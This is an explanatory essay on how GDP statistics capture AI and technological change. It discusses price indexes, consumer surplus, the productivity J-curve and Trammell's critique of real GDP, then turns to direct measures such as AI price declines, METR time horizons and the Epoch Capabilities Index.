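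Even with full pass-through, the bound on extra growth depends on how often one updates the spending weights. AI GDP rose from about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while its price fell by about 91%. A single Fisher calculation for the year gives about 4 extra points of growth, close to their estimate. With continuously updated weights, the average share is about 0.55% and the price falls by 2.4 in log terms, so extra growth is 0.55 × 2.4 = 1.3 points. The same calculation for 2024 gives 0.6 points. These figures are more plausible as upper bounds, and the true effect could be close to zero.

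### Free products and new products

Using a free chatbot adds nothing to consumer spending, however useful the chatbot is. When people do pay, GDP records the price but not the extra amount they would have been willing to pay, which economists call consumer surplus.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed supplementing GDP with a measure called GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. They asked Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month in exchange for different amounts of money. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that they would carry out some of these choices. The typical American user wanted about $40. By combining such values with the number of users, the researchers estimated that including Facebook's benefits would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year after 2004.

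Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis later applied a similar method to generative AI. They found that American users would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP in 2024. If this benefit had grown from nothing over the previous two years, including it in GDP would have added about 0.17 percentage points a year to growth.

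The surveys are better at showing that free services matter than at giving a reliable total. Someone might ask for a lot of money to give up one chatbot and even more to give up all of them, or for very little to give up one if they could switch to a rival. Adding up separate answers can therefore count the same benefit twice or miss part of it. Older products also have large uncounted benefits. Most people would ask for a very large sum to live without running water, but they already had it last year, so it adds nothing to this year's growth.

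Official statistics mismeasure new products even when people pay for them, because a price index can't show a fall in the price of something it doesn't yet include. As Korinek and McKelvey recount, the economist Jerry Hausman found that the US consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because official statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

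### The productivity J-curve

The reorganisation that slows the adoption of AI also distorts the statistics. Statisticians count spending on software and research as investment, but not most of the work of redesigning jobs, training staff and cleaning up data. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that statistics understate the impact of generative AI, partly because they miss such intangible capital.

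Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign how everyone works with AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million, and measured productivity falls 10%, even though the firm has also created something valuable. The next year, all 100 do their usual jobs and are 10% more productive than they were originally. Output rises to $11 million, so measured productivity jumps 22%. The statistics first understate the firm's productivity and then overstate its growth, tracing a J-shaped curve.

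Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. They used companies' share prices to estimate how much unrecorded investment accompanied computers and software. With that investment included, the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. The effect on growth in any one year was much smaller, because the investment had built up over decades.

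There is some direct evidence that AI follows the same path. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a US Census Bureau presentation, Jarmin reports that researchers found a J-curve for AI adoption and productivity in American manufacturing. But the J-curve is also a convenient excuse for disappointing results, since falling productivity could mean either hidden investment or wasted effort. Telling them apart requires either separate evidence of the investment or waiting for the gains.

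The recent rise in US productivity isn't yet evidence of a large effect from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to factors that began before generative AI became widespread, and finds that AI's effect on national productivity has been small.

### Lessons from the earlier productivity slowdown

Economists have had a similar argument before. US labour productivity grew about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% a year over the following decade, just as smartphones and social media spread. Some people suspected that productivity was still growing quickly but that the statistics were missing it.

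In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that official figures understated improvements in computer equipment both before and after growth slowed in 2004. The error affected GDP more in the earlier period because the United States made more of this equipment at home then. Correcting it raised estimated growth before 2004 by more than growth afterwards, which made the estimated slowdown larger.

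Syverson tested the explanation in another way the following year. By 2015, the slowdown was costing the United States around $3 trillion a year in output, and estimates of the uncounted benefits of digital technology were far smaller than that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of other countries. If free digital services explained the slowdown, it should have been larger where people used or produced more digital technology, but there was no clear sign that it was.

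Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and don't claim that errors in measuring AI change headline growth much today. But they think AI could eventually differ from better chips and free websites. Those made people more productive or better off, so their benefits were limited by how much human time and attention was available. AI could remove that limit by replacing human labour. Buyers might then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage instead of with the price of last year's model. AI prices could fall more slowly, and growth in AI capacity would show up more directly in GDP.

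This is a good reason to expect a larger effect on the economy, but not necessarily larger errors in the statistics. If robots build twice as many houses, statisticians can count the houses. They would have more trouble with research, legal advice or medical care, where it is already hard to measure how much quality has improved.

### Revisions and new rules

The BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, then revises it as better data arrive. *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised the estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 by half a percentage point to 2.1%, mainly because imports had been lower than the BEA first estimated. By the end of September, the estimate was 2.5%, according to the Financial Express.

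More detailed information takes years to arrive. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) explains that the September update would add tax data for 2023 because preliminary figures for 2024 were not available. The agency also planned a new price index for consumer software that includes the cost of hosting services.

BEA (2025) describes more extensive updates about every five years, most recently in 2023, which can considerably change estimates for recent years. Apricitas' *America's Economy Was Bigger Than We Thought* reports that one such update raised estimated US GDP by 1.7% and total growth since the start of 2019 from 5.6% to 6.3%.

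Changing the rules takes even longer. In 2014, international guidelines already called for counting sales like Nvidia's as exports, but the BEA said it had no plans to do so. The data were hard to collect, and critics objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home. New guidelines in 2025 made the recommendation more explicit. The UN Statistics Division wants countries to adopt them in 2029 or 2030, and the BEA took five years to implement the previous set.

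These delays are tolerable when growth is 3% a year but would cause serious problems at the threshold for explosive growth:

| Information | Approximate delay | Growth during the delay at 3% a year | Growth during the delay at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of quarterly GDP | 1 month | 0.2% | 2% |
| Detailed tax data | 3 years | 9% | 120% |
| New accounting rules | 5 years | 16% | 271% |

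Statisticians would probably notice that output was growing very quickly, because quarterly estimates rely on faster sources than tax returns. They would know much less about which industries were growing or how much of the increase came from price changes. With tax data three years old, they would be describing an economy less than half the size of the current one.

Private data could shorten some of the delays. The BEA already uses cloud-computing prices from the research company 451 Research, and Brookings proposes combining official surveys with usage data from AI providers to track adoption by industry and region. AI companies would have to agree to share those data, and statisticians would still have to decide how much better one model is than another.

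## Why real GDP growth may not track technological change

Better data would fix delays and missing output, but the economist Philip Trammell argues that real GDP has a problem that would remain even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) describes how growth could slow after full automation even though people became much better off. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) extends the argument. Trammell thinks that, given two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

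### When real growth has a clear meaning

With perfect data, real growth at any moment is the average growth of all goods, weighted by spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of spending. Trammell applies the formula to consumption, but GDP and productivity measures have the same problem because economists construct them the same way.

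The average has a clear meaning if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and those tastes are homothetic, so that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. A single function U can then rank every possible basket of goods, and doubling everything in a basket doubles U. People buy goods until prices are proportional to the extra U that one more unit provides. If a good has a 20% share of spending, 1% more of it therefore raises U by 0.2%, the same amount that it adds to g. Adding up all the goods gives

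g = growth rate of U

So real consumption rises exactly when people become better off. Its level also depends only on what people consume now, because U does.

Real tastes are not homothetic, so people divide their spending differently as they get richer. A starving person spends almost everything on food, while a billionaire spends a tiny share on it. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only good is horses. People can ride them, drink their milk and use their skins, but no number of horses would be as good as everything a middle-class American owns. An index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would still exceed the American's figure if there were enough horses.

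Some proposed improvements to GDP, such as GDP-B or counting meals that people cook at home, add goods that the official figures miss. These additions would make real GDP a better measure of welfare if tastes were homothetic, but they don't solve the problem that arises when tastes aren't.

### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, food is the only good at first. Its quantity grows 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good, however much they have.

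As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less, so food becomes cheap relative to music and people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. GDP growth is an average of food's 5% growth and music's 1%, weighted by spending. As music's share of spending approaches 100%, GDP growth falls towards 1%. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too.

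For example, suppose c units of either good give satisfaction of c/(1 + c), one of the forms that Trammell's formula allows. With 10 units of food and one of music, food accounts for 25% of spending and real GDP grows 2% a year. With 100 units of food and one of music, food accounts for 4% of spending and real GDP grows about 1.15% a year.

Now suppose that quartets disappear again. The table follows a continuously chained index through the whole episode, keeping music at one unit while it exists:

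| Stage | Food | Music | Satisfaction | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 100 |
| Quartets arrive | 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 987 |
| Food grows tenfold | 100 | 1 | 1.49 | 1,298 |
| Quartets disappear | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 14 |

People end up with ten times as much food as at the start, but real GDP has fallen by 86%. If nobody had invented quartets, people would have the same 100 units of food and real GDP would be 1,000. Real GDP falls so far because music made up a much larger share of spending when it disappeared than when it arrived. If food then fell back to 10 units, the economy would be exactly as it was at the start, but real GDP would be 1.4 instead of 100.

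The arrival of quartets raises real GDP at first. Later, real GDP is lower than it would have been without them, because further growth in food adds so little to it. Once there are 1,000 units of food, real GDP is about 1,340 with quartets and 10,000 without them.

Measured real GDP growth between two dates depends on what happened in between, which economists call path dependence. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagines an alternative United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and 2025, but in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Chained growth over the 75 years could be different, even with perfect measurement. In principle, it could be any number if events in between were strange enough.

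Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replies that physicists also use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as the work done in moving an object. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large an economy is or how advanced its technology has become. Calling real GDP a measure of production instead of welfare doesn't help either, because two economies that produce exactly the same things can have different real GDPs.

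### When every good eventually becomes free

The quartet example depends on a good that grows slowly, but Trammell's second model has no such good. In that model, productivity in making each good rises faster and faster until the good becomes free, yet real GDP growth stays constant.

Goods in this model have numbers, and good n becomes free at time n. Before then, a unit of spending at time t buys 1/(n − t) units of it. The satisfaction from x units of a good is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which can't exceed one. Trammell sets people's budgets so that they buy only goods that will become free within one unit of time. If i is the time left until a good becomes free, people buy −ln(i) units of it. Multiplying each good's weight in spending by its growth rate always gives the same result:

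| Time until free (i) | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth rate | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

Output of almost free goods grows extremely quickly, but people spend very little on them. By the time output of a good becomes infinite, its share of spending has fallen to zero and people are buying newer goods. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant 400% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, but if it is a century, growth is 4% a year.

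Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so in a sense output of that book is already infinite. People now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that a similar process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since the demographic transition. Before then, the world economy grew mainly by supporting more people, and since then it has grown mainly through new kinds of goods. He also cites research by James Bessen, which found that important categories of goods took a growing share of GDP and then a shrinking one.

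*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each period. In this model, measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

However, constant growth reasonably describes some of what happens in Trammell's model. Goods become free at a steady pace, and total satisfaction rises by the same amount in each period. If automation made goods go through the same stages a hundred times faster, measured growth would be a hundred times higher. The model therefore shows that explosive growth in every good doesn't imply explosive growth in GDP, but not that GDP growth wouldn't reflect a general speed-up in technology.

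### Why GDP still tracks prosperity in practice

People in countries with higher GDP usually live better, and most countries are better off than they were a century ago. Trammell accepts both points but argues that these correlations would exist even if faster growth were always a bad sign for the future.

Suppose output of food grows 5% a year, quartet performances 2.5%, haircuts 1.67%, and the nth good 5/n percent. Each new good makes people better off, but if inventors stop at the nth good, long-run growth falls to 5/n percent. Among possible futures, the more prosperous ones would therefore always have slower long-run growth. Yet at any given time, countries with higher GDP could buy more of the existing goods, and GDP and living standards would both fall during bad harvests and recessions and rise over centuries. Historical data can't show which future is better, because they cover only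 the path technology took.

Inventing more goods might slow growth. If a fixed number of researchers divide their time among more products, each product improves more slowly. Where companies learn by making things, they also learn slowly at first, because they make few of a new good. But variety doesn't always slow growth, since some new goods, such as computer chips, have grown much faster than older ones.

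### Why old prices are no solution

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, points out that US real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960. He guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of a laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income, if anyone could have made it at all. He argues that GDP has risen so little because goods lose weight in it as they get cheaper, so growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing.

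This describes an index that uses recent prices throughout better than it describes a chained one. Suppose transistors always account for 1% of spending, their price falls by a factor of a trillion (Wentworth's rough figure for the period since 1960), their quantity rises by the same factor, and nothing else changes. Real GDP then rises about 1% when measured at the latest prices, 32% with a continuously chained index, and ten billion-fold at the original prices. A chained index gives transistors little weight in any one year, but it still counts their earlier growth.

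The ten billion-fold figure shows why going back to fixed old prices would not help, as the computers-and-haircuts example did on a smaller scale. Wentworth thinks GDP at 1960 prices at least indicates how strange today's world would seem to someone from 1960. Trammell disagrees, and imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. At a dollar a litre, the juice would be worth about ten million times annual gross world product, but the only benefit would be free orange juice for people near a beach.

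Chained GDP can rise even when prices and quantities end up where they started. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, a satirical 2024 post by Wentworth, describes an economy with two goods, one costing $1 and the other $10. People switch from buying mostly the cheap good to buying mostly the expensive one, and measured output rises fivefold. The two prices then swap, and people switch again. Wentworth calculates that once prices and quantities have returned to their starting values, chained GDP is 25.5 times as high.

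No one with fixed tastes would make these purchases, because in the second year people choose one basket over another they could easily afford, and in the fourth year they make the opposite choice. The example therefore only works if tastes change, or if spending moves between people who want different things. Trammell's quartet example is more worrying because tastes stay the same.

### Objections to Trammell's argument

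In an example from Trammell's 2025 post, the economy produces a single good, and output grows 2% a year before full automation. Automation raises growth to 30% a year and also makes a new good possible. After 14 years, people spend only 1/67 of their money on the old good. Output of the old good then begins growing 100% a year, while output of the new good stops growing. Because real GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending, it falls to 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5%. If the new good had never existed, growth would have been 100%, although people would have been worse off.

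In an online discussion of the post, a commenter argued that this was just Baumol's cost disease, with people spending more and more on whatever improves slowly. Trammell agreed that the effect is the same. But economists usually expect the slowly improving good to be something only people can make, so they assume full automation would remove the bottleneck. In his example, machines make everything, and the bottleneck is a good that didn't exist before.

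The commenter also thought the past should be a fair guide, because people's tastes have always shifted as they got richer and there is no obvious reason why a shift that slows growth should coincide with automation. Trammell accepted this for a technology that only speeds up the existing course of progress, but he expects AI to change which goods people can make as well as how quickly they make them. The shift also wouldn't have to come immediately. Growth of 30% a year would soon make the economy hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want.

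Output of new goods might also grow quickly, especially if machines do most of the work of making them. Trammell agreed that such goods could raise GDP growth instead of lowering it, but he pointed to his second model as evidence that GDP growth can stay constant even when output of every good accelerates.

Another objection is that some wants have no limit. If even a few people wanted to explore other galaxies or build planet-sized computers, they could keep spending on those projects until they reached the limits of physics. This is a good reason to doubt that demand for everything will run out, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. In Trammell's 2025 example, both goods can provide unlimited satisfaction, yet growth falls to 1.5%. GDP growth depends on how quickly people can expand production of the things they spend most on. If output of the old good kept accelerating, GDP growth would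 accelerate too, at 1/67 of the pace.

Trammell told the commenter that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of automation. His examples therefore show that GDP growth could be low after full automation, but not that this is the most likely outcome.

### How fast growth might become

Trammell expects full automation eventually. To estimate how fast the economy would then grow, he starts with self-reproducing capital, where growth equals the saving rate times the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. He bases that number on octopuses, some of which can reproduce 250,000-fold a year. With a saving rate of 20%, the economy would grow 50,000-fold in a year, more than a million times today's growth rate.

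This is only a peak rate, which Trammell defines as one that lasts long enough for output to grow at least tenfold. If the 50,000-fold rise happened at a constant growth rate over the year, output would grow tenfold in about 11 weeks. Octopuses need food and space to multiply this quickly, and robots would need energy and materials, so such growth couldn't last long on Earth.

Trammell thinks there is a one in three chance that a scarce good will permanently hold GDP growth below ten times today's rate. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested roads and flight paths, some aspects of government, and the human touch. Several of these would limit GDP growth only because people can buy them, so a ban on renting beaches or hiring people could make GDP growth explode while making everyone worse off.

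If no such good gets in the way, he thinks there is a 25% chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate, because of new goods, regulation or slow adoption. He gives another 25% chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. The probability of a peak below ten times today's rate is therefore

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

So his median forecast is that growth will peak at around 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. In his interview with Epoch AI, he also considered a tenfold rise within fifty years more likely than not. He said it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth near today's rate indefinitely, though measured growth could stay slow for a while as the world changed dramatically.

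These probabilities are mostly Trammell's personal judgements, and he says he is better at finding insights than at weighing them. Biology shows that very fast reproduction is physically possible, but not how quickly robots could copy themselves or what rich people would buy. The very wide range is the more useful part of his forecast, because it shows how little he thinks growth theory can tell us about an economy so different from today's.

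### What to measure instead

Trammell doesn't think any single number can replace GDP, so he suggests different measures for different questions. He would track energy consumption to find out how quickly humanity is using up the physical resources available to it. This measure avoids the problem of weighting goods by their prices, but it doesn't show whether people use the energy for anything valuable.

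*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes an index of living standards based on the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount that people would pay for a reduction in risk that saves one life on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the VSL is $13.7 million, which is the US Department of Transportation figure used in the paper.

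People who enjoy life more would give up more to stay alive, but they would also pay more if an extra dollar meant less to them. The VSL is the remaining lifetime's satisfaction divided by the value of an extra dollar. As in the formula that links bond yields to growth, interest rates show how quickly that value falls over time. This gives

growth of lifetime satisfaction = growth of VSL + ρ − i

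where ρ is impatience and i is the interest rate. The formula needs no price index, and it includes the benefits of new goods, freedom and a better environment.

Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States grew 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With impatience of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime satisfaction grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. Another way of estimating the VSL gives a fivefold rise in lifetime satisfaction, while conventional calculations based on consumption give only a doubling.

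The results are very sensitive to the inputs. The main estimate uses an interest rate one percentage point above the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. If the correct rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime satisfaction has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the main estimate implies a fall of about 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe after decades of improvements in medicine and technology. Economists often estimate the VSL from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and full automation would remove that source of data.

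Trammell tentatively keeps real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world feels like it is changing. If people's attention to goods is roughly proportional to their spending on them, a spending-weighted average like GDP growth measures that feeling reasonably well. Path dependence is less of a problem here, because the order of events can also affect how dramatic a change feels. But people now use free services for hours a day, so their spending is an increasingly poor guide to their attention.

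## Measuring technology directly: prices, capabilities, energy and adoption

Researchers can also measure technological change without GDP. They can track what a fixed level of AI performance costs, how difficult a task AI can do, how quickly other technologies improve, and how much energy, equipment and AI people use. Each measure covers only part of the economy, and several could change quickly while technology in general advanced at its usual pace.

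### The price of a given level of AI performance

Nordhaus measured the price of light instead of the price of lamps. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, takes the same approach to AI. It uses five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and finds the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. It counts the cost per question, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token.

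Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold a year, to 7.9% of its starting level (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079).

Some prices have fallen much faster. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 could score 75%, adjusted for lucky guesses, at 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a newer OpenAI model matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year.

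The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, by 66% a quarter on average. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many recently reached levels it includes. Companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

The study compares AI with four earlier technologies, using rates that Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, lists:

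| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity (US) | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 5% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 14% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 34% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 46% |
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 92% |

Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI falls as much in one year as the price of DNA sequencing fell in about four.

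The comparison favours AI because it compares three years of AI prices with decades of prices for the other technologies. Over a similarly short period, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, or more than fivefold a year, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. AI prices have fallen only about one and a half times as fast as that. Roodman and Bye argue that the AI trend goes back to 2021, but their evidence for the earlier years is coarser, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes those years as an extrapolation.

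Developers may also train models specifically for popular tests, which would exaggerate the fall in prices. Most buyers don't switch to the cheapest model every month, so they save less than the study implies. Some readers have objected that investors are subsidising AI companies' losses, but this could explain much of the trend only if the subsidy kept growing relative to costs. A subsidy that covered a constant share of costs would lower prices without changing how fast they fall.

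Other estimates of this kind vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of prices per token found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score.

### Prices across the whole market

Tracking the lowest price for a given score shows how quickly the best deal improves. A price index must also cover the rest of the market, including models that are expensive for what they do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds such an index from 21,024 list prices between February 2024 and August 2026.

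The simplest method, called "matched-model", tracks the price of each AI model over time. By this measure, prices fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The method misses most of the improvement because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index.

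Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and removes that part from the price change:

change at constant capability = change in average price − β × change in average capability

Prices here are in logarithms, and β is how much the price rises with each extra unit of capability. Average prices rose 0.07 a year, but the second term was 0.58 because the models on sale became much more capable. The result is 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, or a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when several cheap and capable models appeared. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

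A fall of 40% a year is far slower than Epoch AI's 92%. The studies cover different periods and levels of performance, and Zhu's main index follows the average listing instead of the cheapest. Using the average can't explain the whole gap, since even the cheapest models above a fixed capability level in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year. Epoch AI's figures also account for the number of tokens a model needs to answer a question, which Zhu's don't.

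Buyers care most about the price of a completed task. Zhu calculated this too, and whether it rises or falls depends on the method and the months covered. The price per task rises 36% a year in a series that starts in April 2025, more than doubles in one that starts in September 2025, and falls 38% in one that starts in March 2026. All three are compatible with no change, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier, stronger result. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model uses per task comes from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also can't be used to test the 13-fold decline, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman and Emberson identify as the cheapest at some level of performance.

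Like Korinek and McKelvey's deflator, Epoch AI's figure measures the price of answering test questions. The cost of finished work also includes retries, checking and human approval.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of human time. To build its time horizon, it collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then has each AI system attempt every task about six times and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

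p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, and AI systems usually finish them much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

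METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. It later corrected an error that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked whether horizons were growing only because developers were spending more on computation. The doubling time stayed close to three months even when Redwood counted only successes that cost little compared with human labour. However, AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look lower than they are.

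Each estimate is imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If horizons double every three months, the two ends of that interval are about six months of progress apart.

A more serious problem is that METR has run out of difficult tasks, so its measure could stop working just when progress is fastest. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. In May 2026, it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In early October, that was still the last update in its log. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they would grow from 16 to 160 hours in under ten months, and a single human attempt at a 160-hour task takes four working weeks.

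The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can usually check the answers, and they don't require knowing a company's history or persuading a colleague. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and AI does worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in every office job.

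### An index of many benchmarks

Single benchmarks become useless once the best models answer nearly every question. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many tests, much as an exam board compares students who took different papers. Its basic assumption is that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can estimate all these values together. Easy tests then rank the older models and hard ones the newer models, on a single scale. Epoch AI chose the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In November 2026, it adopted a new statistical method to improve the estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

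The best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The difference means that AI progress has more than doubled in speed only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

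Suppose the best model scores 130, 136 and 150 in three successive years. The second gain is more than twice the first. If someone relabelled the scores 100, 110 and 120, the models would keep their ranks, but progress would look steady. Epoch AI's spacing is less arbitrary because it follows from the formula and the test results. But another reasonable formula or collection of tests could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

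Zhu found signs that models may have seen six of the capability scale's ten main benchmarks during training, and recalculated the scale without them. The ranking of models barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline slowed from 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. Price indexes and claims that progress has accelerated both depend on the size of the gaps between models, not only on their ranking.

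The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential. At 14 ECI points a year and one doubling of time horizons every 89 days, each doubling corresponds to about 3.4 points, so a constant gain in ECI is exponential growth in time horizons. Hours are at least a familiar unit, but going from one hour to two isn't obviously the same advance as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its models before they receive specialised training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is exactly defined, and text is harder to run out of than exam questions. But the same fall in perplexity might produce a useful new ability or hardly any visible change.

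A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### How quickly other technologies improve

If AI speeds up technology in general, then batteries, engines and medical scanners should improve faster. The engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues collected decades of performance data for 28 technologies, using measures such as energy stored per dollar or data transmitted per second. Typical improvement rates ranged from about 3% a year for electric motors to about 65% for optical telecommunications.

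In 2021, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee extended this to 1,757 technologies, covering almost every American patent. Most of these have no direct performance data, so the researchers estimated their rates of improvement from patent citations. Among the original 28, technologies whose patents were more central to the citation network had improved faster. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 229% for some network software. More than four-fifths of them are below 25%.

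These rates are a useful baseline because they stay fairly constant for long periods. But there is no natural way to average them. Counting every technology equally gives hair removal as much weight as computer memory, while weighting them by spending brings back the problems of GDP. The list also can't include technologies that don't exist yet.

The data on computing hardware show no acceleration so far. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, almost exactly the rate at which computing improved between 1940 and 2001. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year and better hardware accounts for 1.5-fold, the remaining fall of almost ninefold must come from other sources, such as better software, smaller models and thinner profit margins.

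### Patents and scientific papers

Patents and papers are easy to count, but the counts are a poor measure of the speed of progress. The number of scientific papers has long grown about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 17 years, but output per person has grown much more slowly, partly because discoveries get harder to make. Patent numbers also depend on laws, fees and government subsidies, and a few patents are extremely valuable while most earn nothing.

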